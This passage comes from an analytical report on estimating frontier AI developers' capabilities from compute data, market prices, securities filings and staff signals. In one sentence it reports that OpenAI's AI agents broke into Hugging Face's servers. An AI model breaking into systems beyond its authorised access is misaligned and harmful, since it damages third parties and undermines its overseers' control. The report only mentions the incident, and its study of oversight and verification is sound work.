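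The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the world's working AI compute if chips take one quarter to install and 51% if they take two. Other companies use the rest for work such as recommending videos, generating images and running smaller language models. The five developers' shares of their combined compute score about 2,200 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, whereas five equal shares would score 2,000. So at the end of 2025 compute was spread fairly evenly among the leaders, and none had enough extra hardware to pull far ahead of all the others by scale alone. The ranges are too wide to show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had the most.

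These figures are now almost a year old, and compute is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, and reports that its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic may therefore have caught up with OpenAI, but this can't be confirmed from spending alone, because the price each company pays for a chip-hour is private.

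Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use.

By country, the United States is far ahead. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, attribute 1.12 million of 20.2 million H100e to China, or about 5.5%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a database entry, puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e and 170 MW. The data centre has 7% of the compute of the largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. National shares could change quickly, because they depend partly on American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a scenario in which the United States exports three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026. An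 H200 counts as one H100e, so those exports would be nearly three times the Chinese total in Epoch AI's data.

### Whether anyone could hide a large site

Treaty researchers, unlike most market analysts, ask whether somebody could build a data centre and keep it secret. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e, if the owner isn't trying to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect because their cooling equipment starts to look like that of a hospital or an office block. The two researchers don't think anyone can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although one at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

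The 10 MW figure comes from a single test of an image classifier, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the ones below. But recognising a data centre in a given picture is easier than searching a country for one. To take invented numbers, if a country had a million industrial buildings, including 1,000 large data centres, and the classifier recognised all of these but wrongly flagged 1% of the other buildings, inspectors would have about 11,000 buildings to check. About one in eleven would be a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists is less optimistic, and thinks it may not be feasible to find even very large sites from images alone without some idea of where to look.

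Combining several kinds of evidence would work better. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes using infrared images together with information from data-centre suppliers and inspections of suspect sites. Analysing electricity grids could also help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) calculates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, but adds that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a state might be able to power a site without using the grid.

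This is more encouraging for measuring the frontier than for enforcing a treaty. On the same assumptions as before, a hidden site with 100,000 H100e would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. Treaty inspectors have to worry about the smallest site that could do something dangerous, and that minimum size is falling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips deliver 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, and better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Someone who wants to know who is ahead needs to find the largest sites, and Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

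A private developer in the United States doesn't usually need to hide its data centres, and the location of Colossus, for example, is well known. But the developer can keep the work inside them private, and satellites and power bills would not be enough to reveal it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues, finds that checking how data centres are used appears possible within a few years of serious effort, but one such scheme would involve installing special hardware in them.

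### Tenants, shared sites and smuggled chips

Rented capacity seriously complicates comparisons between developers. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent the whole of its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic. The site has about 300,000 H100e, and its roof, fans and substations did not have to change for the new tenant. An analyst who missed the deal and used the end-2025 medians would have estimated that Anthropic had 1.9 times as much compute as SpaceXAI. Counting Colossus 1 as Anthropic's compute instead of SpaceXAI's raises the ratio to 4.7. That deal became public, but Epoch AI says that the arrangement for any particular data centre is often secret.

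A cloud provider knows who its customers are. A customer could try to disguise a large training run by splitting it into many small jobs, but Seferis and Fist (2026) conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* that a provider could probably detect this. Outsiders benefit only if the provider shares what it knows, voluntarily or because a law requires it.

Shared sites cause similar trouble inside large companies. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with services such as recommendation systems. This is why the top of DeepMind's range is two and a half times the bottom. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the entry for a site with an estimated 199,000 H100e, lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". The boundary is unclear even for OpenAI and Anthropic, because cloud companies also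 run the two developers' models for their own customers. Counting that work differently could change the estimates by 10% to 25%.

Two developers can't use the same chip at the same time, so estimates of each developer's compute shouldn't add up to more than the world total. A mistake about which developer rents a data center shifts compute from one developer to another without adding to that total. This check is weak, though, because more than half of the world's AI compute may belong to companies outside the leading five.

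Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips when Nvidia sells them, so chips that are later smuggled remain in the world total but are listed under the wrong owner or country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) says that chips already in smuggling networks will need tracking of their own. Smugglers could also supply parts for chips that a country makes itself. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-speed memory in 2028 as its whole domestic supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

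The number of untraced chips limits how much compute a secret owner could have. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace much of the remainder too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If all of those were in China, its share would rise from 5.5% to about 10%. A single hidden developer with all of them would have had about as much compute as Meta's laboratory at the end of 2025. It would also need around 1.4 GW to run them and space for cooling equipment.

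## The view that market prices reveal hidden capability

A developer's chips and buildings indicate how much computing it could have done, but not how capable the resulting systems are. Traders may sometimes know more. Anyone who knows, or guesses correctly, that a company has made a breakthrough can profit by buying its shares or those of its suppliers. The buying pushes up the public share price, so outsiders might learn something from it without having inside information themselves.

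### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

The idea owes much of its appeal to Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US military. In the early 1950s the United States was developing the hydrogen bomb, and Alchian wanted to know which metal it contained. RAND's engineers and physicists wouldn't tell him, because the bomb's design was secret by law. Alchian used a government yearbook to find the companies that produced lithium, beryllium, thorium and other candidates, and asked a broker for their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's had risen sharply, and lithium was the right answer. He circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", but RAND's head soon had him withdraw it.

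The memo is lost, but *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) reconstructed the study. Newhard took the metals' producers from the 1954 yearbook, kept those with publicly traded shares, and collected the share prices from the *Wall Street Journal*. He left out Westinghouse, Monsanto and DuPont because they were too large and diversified for one metal to move their shares. On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded Castle Bravo, its first hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel. The table shows how the shares moved before and after the test.

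| Company | Main candidate metal | Two months before the test | March 1954 | All of 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation | Lithium | +73% | +28% | +461% |
| Beryllium Corporation | Beryllium | +10% | −5% | +64% |
| American Smelting | Thallium | +2% | +15% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | −12% | +20% | +62% |
| Dow Jones index | – | +5% | +2% | +43% |

Lithium Corporation's shares hardly moved in the first days after the test, when the government had announced only that it had tested an "atomic device". By March 23 they were 48% above their pre-test level. Newhard thinks the earlier rise in January and February may have come from people trading on inside information, which was then legal.

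It is less clear that the share price revealed a secret. On January 28, 1954, the *Wall Street Journal* described lithium as the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb, so by then investors could have read about it in a newspaper. In November 1953 the company had also reported nine-month earnings of 26 cents a share, up from 3 cents a year earlier, and lithium had many civilian uses, such as greases and ceramics. Alchian's memory doesn't quite fit the records either. He recalled a price of about $13 in December 1953, but the shares ended that year at about $5 and didn't reach $13 until three weeks after the test. Either he wrote the memo later than he remembered, or he drew his conclusion from a much smaller rise.

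### How an event study works

Alchian compared the prices by eye. Economists now do this more formally with an event study, in which they calculate how far a share moved beyond what it would probably have done anyway:

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market

Researchers base the prediction on how much the share usually moved with the whole market during a period before the event. They then compare the abnormal return with the share's ordinary daily variation, since a 3% fall is more unusual for a stable share than for a volatile one.

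The loss of the space shuttle Challenger suits this method well because almost nobody expected it and its exact time is known. The shuttle exploded at 11:39 a.m. on January 28, 1986. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) studied the shares of the shuttle's four main contractors. The table uses the paper's figures and assumes, for simplicity, that each share normally moves exactly in step with the Dow Jones index, which rose by 1.13% on the day of the explosion. Usual variation is the standard deviation of the share's daily returns over the previous three months.

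| Contractor | Actual return | Predicted return | Abnormal return | Usual variation | Abnormal return ÷ usual variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | −11.86% | 1.13% | −12.99% | 1.86% | −7.0 |
| Lockheed | −2.14% | 1.13% | −3.27% | 1.36% | −2.4 |
| Martin Marietta | −3.25% | 1.13% | −4.38% | 1.79% | −2.4 |
| Rockwell | −2.48% | 1.13% | −3.61% | 1.79% | −2.0 |

Morton Thiokol had made the booster rockets, and a presidential commission concluded more than four months later that their seals had failed in the cold. Maloney and Mulherin compared each share with its own recent average rather than with the index. By that measure, the other three falls look fairly ordinary, at less than two standard deviations, but Thiokol's is still 6.5 standard deviations, so it stands out with either benchmark.

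Thiokol also depended more on NASA, which accounted for 18% of its sales, compared with 9% to 12% for the others. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that this dependence would explain a fall of only about 4.5%. Thiokol lost $200 million in market value that day, close to their estimate of what the disaster eventually cost it, mostly because it stopped bidding for a later rocket contract.

Thiokol's share price did not stand out at first. Just after noon Martin Marietta was down 8.5%, while Thiokol was down only 6% when its shares resumed trading at 12:36. The better early clue was that the New York Stock Exchange had halted trading in Thiokol 13 minutes after the explosion because sellers far outnumbered buyers. Maloney and Mulherin could not find out who brought the information to the market. Thiokol's engineers knew about the seals and had advised against launching that morning. A database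 of insider trades shows none by anyone at Thiokol that day, but engineers and junior managers didn't have to report theirs.

In *Explosive returns*, Struby (2024) applied the method to lithium in late 1953, when Alchian said he had been watching the shares. Struby estimated normal returns from January to July of that year and added up the abnormal returns from August onwards. Lithium Corporation's total became statistically significant in mid-November and mostly stayed so until mid-December, which supports Alchian. But the result depends on which months are used to estimate normal returns. If that period ends in June instead of July, the weekly returns pass only a weaker test. If it also includes the later months of 1954, the total is generally insignificant until the end of March, after Castle Bravo.

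Information that leaks slowly is much harder to detect in a share price than sudden news, because random variation accumulates. Thiokol's shares fell 12% in one day, more than six times their usual daily variation of 1.86%. If the same fall had taken 60 trading days, it would have been indistinguishable from chance, which alone would typically have moved the price by about 14% (1.86% × √60). When a developer quietly trains a strong model, analysts have no date on which to look for an abnormal return.

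### Interest rates as a forecast

A share price mainly concerns one company. Interest rates may show what investors expect from AI as a whole. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued this in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and then more formally in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases they lend less and borrow more, which pushes up the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. In its simplest form the relationship is:

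real rate ≈ impatience + risk aversion × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

Impatience is the extra return people want just for waiting. Risk aversion here measures how quickly additional money loses value to people as they get richer.

With impatience of 1%, risk aversion of 1 and no chance of extinction, certain growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and certain growth of 30% gives 31%. If there is a one-in-five chance of 30% growth and growth is otherwise 2%, expected growth is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%, and the formula gives a rate of 8.6%. An exact calculation gives a lower rate, about 7.7%, because savings are worth more to people if the boom never comes, so they give that possibility extra weight. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would add roughly one percentage point.

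Chow and colleagues calculated that a 50% chance by 2032 of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, should have raised the 30-year real interest rate in the United States by 6.5 percentage points. The actual rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that investors thought such AI very unlikely within ten years, and that anyone who disagreed could make a great deal of money by betting on higher rates. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

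The evidence linking real interest rates to growth is better than the evidence linking them to extinction risk. Chow and colleagues show that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada have tended to precede faster growth. For extinction, they have to rely on how people respond to changes in their own life expectancy. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment gave them longer to live. The formula also predicts similar rates for both outcomes, so it can't be used to tell which one investors expect. When Chow and colleagues raised the assumed chance that transformative AI would destroy humanity from 0% to 100%, the predicted 30-year rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

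They consider share prices a worse guide, because faster growth raises future profits while higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today. They cite Challenger and lithium as examples of how much information market prices can reflect, but they overstate the lithium case. They write that lithium shares rose 461% after the announcement of the first hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, while shares of other metal producers were flat. By Newhard's figures, part of that rise came before the test, and the other producers' shares gained more than 60%.

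Other economists doubt that AI would raise rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the risk-free rate falls almost to zero. This can happen if AI mainly enriches people who own shares, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds expect to have less to spend. Rates also depend on much more than AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite a Federal Reserve governor's argument that tariffs and other recent fiscal policies were putting strong downward pressure on the natural rate, the level where real rates settle in the long run.

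### What bonds do when a model comes out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) avoided some of these problems by looking at how rates changed around AI news. Their first version used 15 release dates, as MIT Sloan reported. The July 2026 version uses 30, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

Long-term yields on US government bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. They fell mostly around the 17 releases when the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved to an earlier date for the arrival of general AI. Around the other 13, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

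Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years to test how easily chance could produce such falls. For all 30 releases together, the falls over 15 trading days on either side were larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.039, after allowing for the number of bonds they examined). Over 30 days on either side, the result was not significant (p = 0.13). It is also hard to tell which model the market was reacting to, because there were 16 release dates in 2025 and an average trading day that year fell within about four of the longer windows.

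Yields fell, but the simple formula predicts that they should rise if good AI news means faster growth. Taken literally, a model like that one implies that the average release lowered investors' forecasts of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations like Maresca's, in which yields fall even though investors expect faster growth, and say that their data can't determine which explanation is right. Investors probably did react to the releases, but economists can't yet say whether the news made them more optimistic.

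In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which builds on this work, the economist Björkegren found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open-weight ones. Investors may therefore care about who controls a model as well as what it can do, so even when AI causes a change in yields, that change does not measure capability alone.

### Looking for a hidden model

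The finding by Andrews and Farboodi most relevant to hidden capability is that yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before model releases, when a few outsiders already had access to some of the models. METR, for instance, received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days early. Somebody may have been trading on early knowledge, but rumours or a rival's recent release could produce the same pattern. Trading volumes in government bonds were not unusual. A trader who knew about an impressive new model would more naturally have bought Nvidia shares than a 20-year government bond, yet those shares mostly moved no more than they would have by chance.

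Even if informed traders did move the bond market, outsiders could not have told from bond yields which developer was ahead, because yields reflect what investors expect of the whole economy over many years. To compare Anthropic's unreleased models with Google's, they would need a price that depends heavily on one developer, as Lithium Corporation's share price depended on one metal.

A breakthrough is hard to detect in the share price of a large parent company. Suppose it adds 20% to the value of an AI laboratory that accounts for a tenth of its parent's value. The parent's shares should rise by 2%, which is unremarkable if they usually vary by 1.8% a day. If the laboratory's shares traded separately and usually varied by the same amount, the 20% rise would be about eleven times the usual variation. The problem is serious for Google DeepMind, because its parent, Alphabet, also owns a huge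 advertising business. Suppliers' share prices are not much help, because Nvidia sells to so many AI companies that a rise in its shares wouldn't show which of them had made a breakthrough.

Now that its shares are listed, Anthropic is the closest comparison to Lithium Corporation. However, Struby used seven months of ordinary trading to estimate how lithium shares normally moved, and Anthropic's shares have traded for only a few weeks. It is also unclear whether its shares should rise or fall when its models improve. They rose after the training delay, and an analyst who assumed that investors always reward more capability might have taken that as a sign of a breakthrough. A model that the company uses only for research might earn nothing for years, and even investors who knew about it could reasonably disagree about its value.

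The people who know most about a hidden model usually have the least freedom to trade on it. Insiders could legally buy lithium shares in 1954, but American courts turned against such trading in the 1960s, and Congress passed major restrictions in the 1980s. The more closely insiders obey these rules, the less prices can reveal. Some may find ways around them. Maloney and Mulherin suggest that Thiokol employees could have bought shares in the other shuttle contractors, and an AI researcher could buy shares in a supplier. But an outsider would struggle to tell those purchases from everybody else's.

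Prediction markets, where people bet on specific events, can at least name a developer. A contract might pay $1 if a particular company announces a model with a certain benchmark score by the end of the year. Ignoring fees and the cost of tying up money, its price should be roughly:

price = $1 × chance that the model exists × chance that the company announces it if it exists

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company announces a new model by a deadline. If traders are 80% sure that the model exists, but see only a 25% chance that the company would announce it in time, the contract will cost 20 cents. An employee who knew that the model existed, but nothing about the company's plans, would value the contract at 25 cents and have little reason to bet. An employee who knew that the announcement was coming before the deadline would pay almost a dollar. A sudden jump in the price is therefore more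 likely to come from a leak of the announcement date than from a leak of the model's existence. A contract on whether the model exists would avoid this problem, but someone with access to the company would have to settle it.

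## What company filings and investor disclosures reveal

Securities law brings out information about a company more directly than share prices do, since prices can reveal a secret only if someone who knows it trades on it. A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a long description of its business, and investors can sue if the description is false. Anthropic published its first in October 2026, so outsiders now have official disclosures from a leading AI developer that does little besides AI.

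### What a listed company has to disclose

A company that wants to list in the United States files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. The statement describes the company's business, finances, ownership and lawsuits, and the main risks to investors, known as risk factors. The company can amend the statement several times, and it cannot sell shares until the registration takes effect. Once listed, it files an audited annual report, shorter unaudited quarterly reports, and a further report within days of certain events, which include a change of chief executive but not the completion of a new model.

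The SEC's staff can ask a company for more detail in a registration statement, but they don't verify what it contains. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), no regulator has passed judgement on the filing's accuracy or adequacy. The threat of lawsuits is a better reason to believe the filing, because investors who sue over a false registration statement don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

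Much of disclosure law depends on whether a fact is material. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. The court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. If a developer worth $2 trillion has an internal model with a 10% chance of adding $100 billion to its value, the expected gain is $10 billion, or 0.5% of the company's value, which its lawyers might well call immaterial. The same expected gain would be 20% of the value of a $50 billion developer. The court set no numerical threshold, but the largest companies clearly have the most room to keep such models secret.

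A company can keep even a material fact secret if no rule requires disclosure and its silence doesn't make its other statements misleading. The duty is stricter when a company registers shares for sale, because it is then liable for omitting anything the SEC's rules require. Those rules cover known trends and significant risks, but they don't require a list of internal models with their test scores. A developer can therefore write that it is working on more capable systems without giving further detail. It would face much greater legal risk if it told investors that its best public model was the best it had while it was using a better one internally.

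Companies can also delay disclosure. Anthropic announced a confidential draft on June 1, 2026, but didn't publish the S-1 until October 26. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company has to publish its drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the series of meetings where it promotes the shares. It may also black out immaterial parts of the contracts it files, such as prices, if it normally keeps them confidential. But the other party's filings sometimes disclose the price. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor site's attempt to reconstruct the accounts before they came out, took the price of one of Anthropic's compute contracts, $1.25 billion a month, from a SpaceX filing.

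### What Anthropic told investors

The table shows how Anthropic's compute bill and revenue have grown. The annual revenue comes from Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese summary of the S-1, and the first-half compute bill comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) covers the unaudited third-quarter results that Anthropic added on November 2. The compute bills for 2023 and the third quarter come from *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

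| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $10.56 |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | about $7.3 billion | $1.60 |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $0.55 |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | almost $10 billion | just under $0.60 |

How Anthropic divides its compute bill matters more for judging hidden capability. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that less than a third of the first-half bill went to serving customers and most went to research and development. That split fits the estimate in the leaked Situational Awareness letter.

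Anthropic has voluntarily disclosed a little more about its research compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they allocate compute and how much of their research is done by AI. The company estimated that during one week in July, AI-driven work used about 12% of its research compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week is a small sample, and such figures don't have to be audited.

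Anthropic's future commitments were hard to total from its October filing. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) puts them at up to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts them at roughly $800 billion. A week later, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion, which included deals signed after September. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) notes that about $213.8 billion of this is for arrangements that are conditional or can be terminated. It also reports that Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion within 12 months of September 30. This near-term figure is more useful for measuring the frontier, because chips due in 2035 can't be used to train next year's models.

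Anthropic was less specific about the models themselves. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese site DoNews, Anthropic added in the November 2 amendment that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without real human supervision and understanding, even if that became technically possible.

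The most revealing passage is a paragraph that Anthropic changed twice in 15 days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress until afterwards. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

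The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy applies if Anthropic observes or expects this doubling. Counting expectations is sensible because a benchmark result arrives only after the research that produced it. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

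Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said that the model had not met the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall progress. Still, someone who followed only Anthropic's safety publications would have missed the change, and outsiders might not have learned of it that week without the listing.

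The news was probably less dramatic than the wording suggested. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated that the company's private figures implied 1.97, so a small revision would have taken it past 2. Lawyers also have a reason to put warnings in a prospectus early, because it is harder for investors to sue over a risk that the company described. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the dangers of AI to sound like a normal company. Changes between versions are therefore a safer guide than how alarming any one version sounds.

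### From dollars to training runs

A research budget sets a rough limit on the size of a training run. Suppose that a developer spends $10 billion on research compute and pays $2 for an hour on one H100 chip. The money buys

$10 billion ÷ $2 = 5 billion chip-hours.

If the chips run at the same 40% of peak speed as in the one-gigawatt example, the budget could pay for

5 × 10⁹ × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

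A developer with these costs could not have trained a model with 10²⁹ FLOP on that budget, even in secret. But this limit, like a count of chips, doesn't show how the developer used the compute. The same money would pay for seven runs of the size Greenblatt suggested for Mythos.

The limit depends heavily on the price per chip-hour. Anthropic told investors that $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute was under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. If it paid $4 an hour for half of a $10 billion bill and $2 for the rest, it would get 3.75 billion chip-hours instead of 5 billion, and the limit would fall to 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The SpaceX contract may be even more expensive. If its $1.25 billion a month paid only for Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, the price would be around $5.70 an hour. A true upper limit therefore requires using the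 lowest price the developer could plausibly have paid.

Anthropic's research compute for the first half of 2026 cost between half and all of the $8.9 billion bill. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed, that would pay for 3.2 to 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The $69.8 billion in payments due by September 2027 can serve as an early indication of future compute. If all of it were spent on H100s at $2 an hour, it would pay for about four million of them for a year, more than three times what Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Some of the money may pay for other things, and Anthropic may sign new contracts in the meantime.

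The calculation is less reliable for companies that own their chips, because accountants spread the cost over the years the chips are in use. A company that buys $10 billion of chips and writes them off evenly over five years reports an expense of $2 billion a year. An analyst who converted that $2 billion into computing power at rental prices could seriously underestimate the chips' capacity. Capital spending or the number of chips is a better starting point for such companies.

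Research spending also affects how outsiders should interpret Anthropic's acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In this model, doubling research compute speeds up progress by 37% even if the researchers, human or AI, get no better. After accounting for the growth in compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration directly to AI. The exponents are assumptions, but an outsider could not attempt this kind of analysis without some idea of the research budget.

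### OpenAI's revenue and the $20 billion difference

Reports of OpenAI's revenue show that figures published without financial accounts can be unreliable. The usual measure is the run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier. In September, news outlets widely reported $70 billion. Axios then reported in October that the true figure was about $20 billion lower. Its sources said the higher figure had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full.

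Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model, and the cloud company passes on $20. The developer can count the full $100 as revenue (gross) or only the $20 it receives (net). The choice doesn't change how much customers use the model or how much money the developer has for chips.

The $70 billion should have looked odd at the time, because at the previous year's growth rate OpenAI would have needed about six months to reach it from $40 billion. It was still the fairer figure to compare with Anthropic's reported $65 billion at the end of July, since Anthropic counts partner sales in full. Using $50 billion makes OpenAI look well behind, but part of that gap is only a difference in accounting. The $50 billion is better for estimating what OpenAI could spend on compute, because the $70 billion would have overstated its revenue by 40%.

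Companies still make such choices in their accounts, but a listed company has to explain them in the notes. Accounts also help correct flattering measures. Before Anthropic filed its third-quarter results, Mowshowitz relayed a Bloomberg report that its adjusted operating margin was 11%. The accounts showed an operating loss of about 3% of revenue, partly because they included a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

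### Which developers reveal the most

Anthropic is unusually easy to study because AI is nearly its whole business. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, files the same kinds of reports, but they give figures for its main business segments rather than full accounts for DeepMind. In 2023 Alphabet began reporting the cost of developing its general AI models in a broad category that also includes corporate expenses. Meta's filings have the same problem because its research spending covers far more than its superintelligence laboratory.

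SpaceX listed in June, a few months after it absorbed xAI. Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that SpaceX's AI business drove the company's first profit since listing. That would be weak evidence of strong models, because SpaceX also earns money by renting data centres to Anthropic. An AI division can become more profitable by renting out compute that it might have used for its own research.

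OpenAI is still private, though Parekh expects it to list next year. Until then, it can choose which figures to publish, and outsiders must infer the rest from leaks and from the filings of its suppliers and investors.

Chinese developers differ in much the same way. Alibaba is a listed conglomerate, so its AI costs are mixed with those of shopping and cloud computing. Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, are closer to Anthropic because they mainly develop AI. Private companies don't have to report to public investors, but they sometimes volunteer details. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek reported that training the model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour.

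The method used above for a $10 billion budget converts those hours into an upper limit of about 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek also published the model's size and the amount of training text. A standard formula uses these to give about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit was only about a fifth too high. Many readers mistook the $5.6 million for the cost of developing the model, but it covered one run and left out earlier research and experiments. Anthropic's investors, by contrast, can see what the company spends on research but can't see its training runs.

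## What staff reveal: hiring, departures, leaks and whistleblowers

Researchers at a developer such as Anthropic can see training runs that its investors can't. The people who write the training code, run the tests and decide who may use the finished model all learn something about what it can do. A company can rent a data centre quietly, but it usually has to recruit in the open, and it can't stop its staff from having friends at other companies or going to work for them. Some people expect any large AI project to become known eventually because so many employees have to know about it.

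AI staff are willing to speak up. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter calling for slower development, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The signatures show only that staff are worried, and outsiders need staff to tell them what the models can do in order to measure frontier capability.

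### Job advertisements, visas and moves between companies

A job advertisement can show what a company plans to do before it has a product. In September 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had hired researchers known for their work on humanoid robots and was advertising for people with related skills. OpenAI had no robot on sale, but competitors could see that it was working on robotics again.

Job advertisements are a poor guide to the size of a project. One advertisement may lead to twenty hires or none, and a company can leave it up for months just to see who applies.

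Visa filings cover fewer people but give firmer details. Before an American employer can sponsor a skilled foreign worker for an H-1B visa, it must file an application with the Department of Labor, which publishes the job title, workplace and pay. Analysts can use this to see where a company is expanding and how much it will pay for a given kind of researcher. Not every filing is a new hire, though, because companies also file when an existing worker renews a visa or moves to another office. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B petitions, so a later fall in filings may reflect the cost more than hiring plans.

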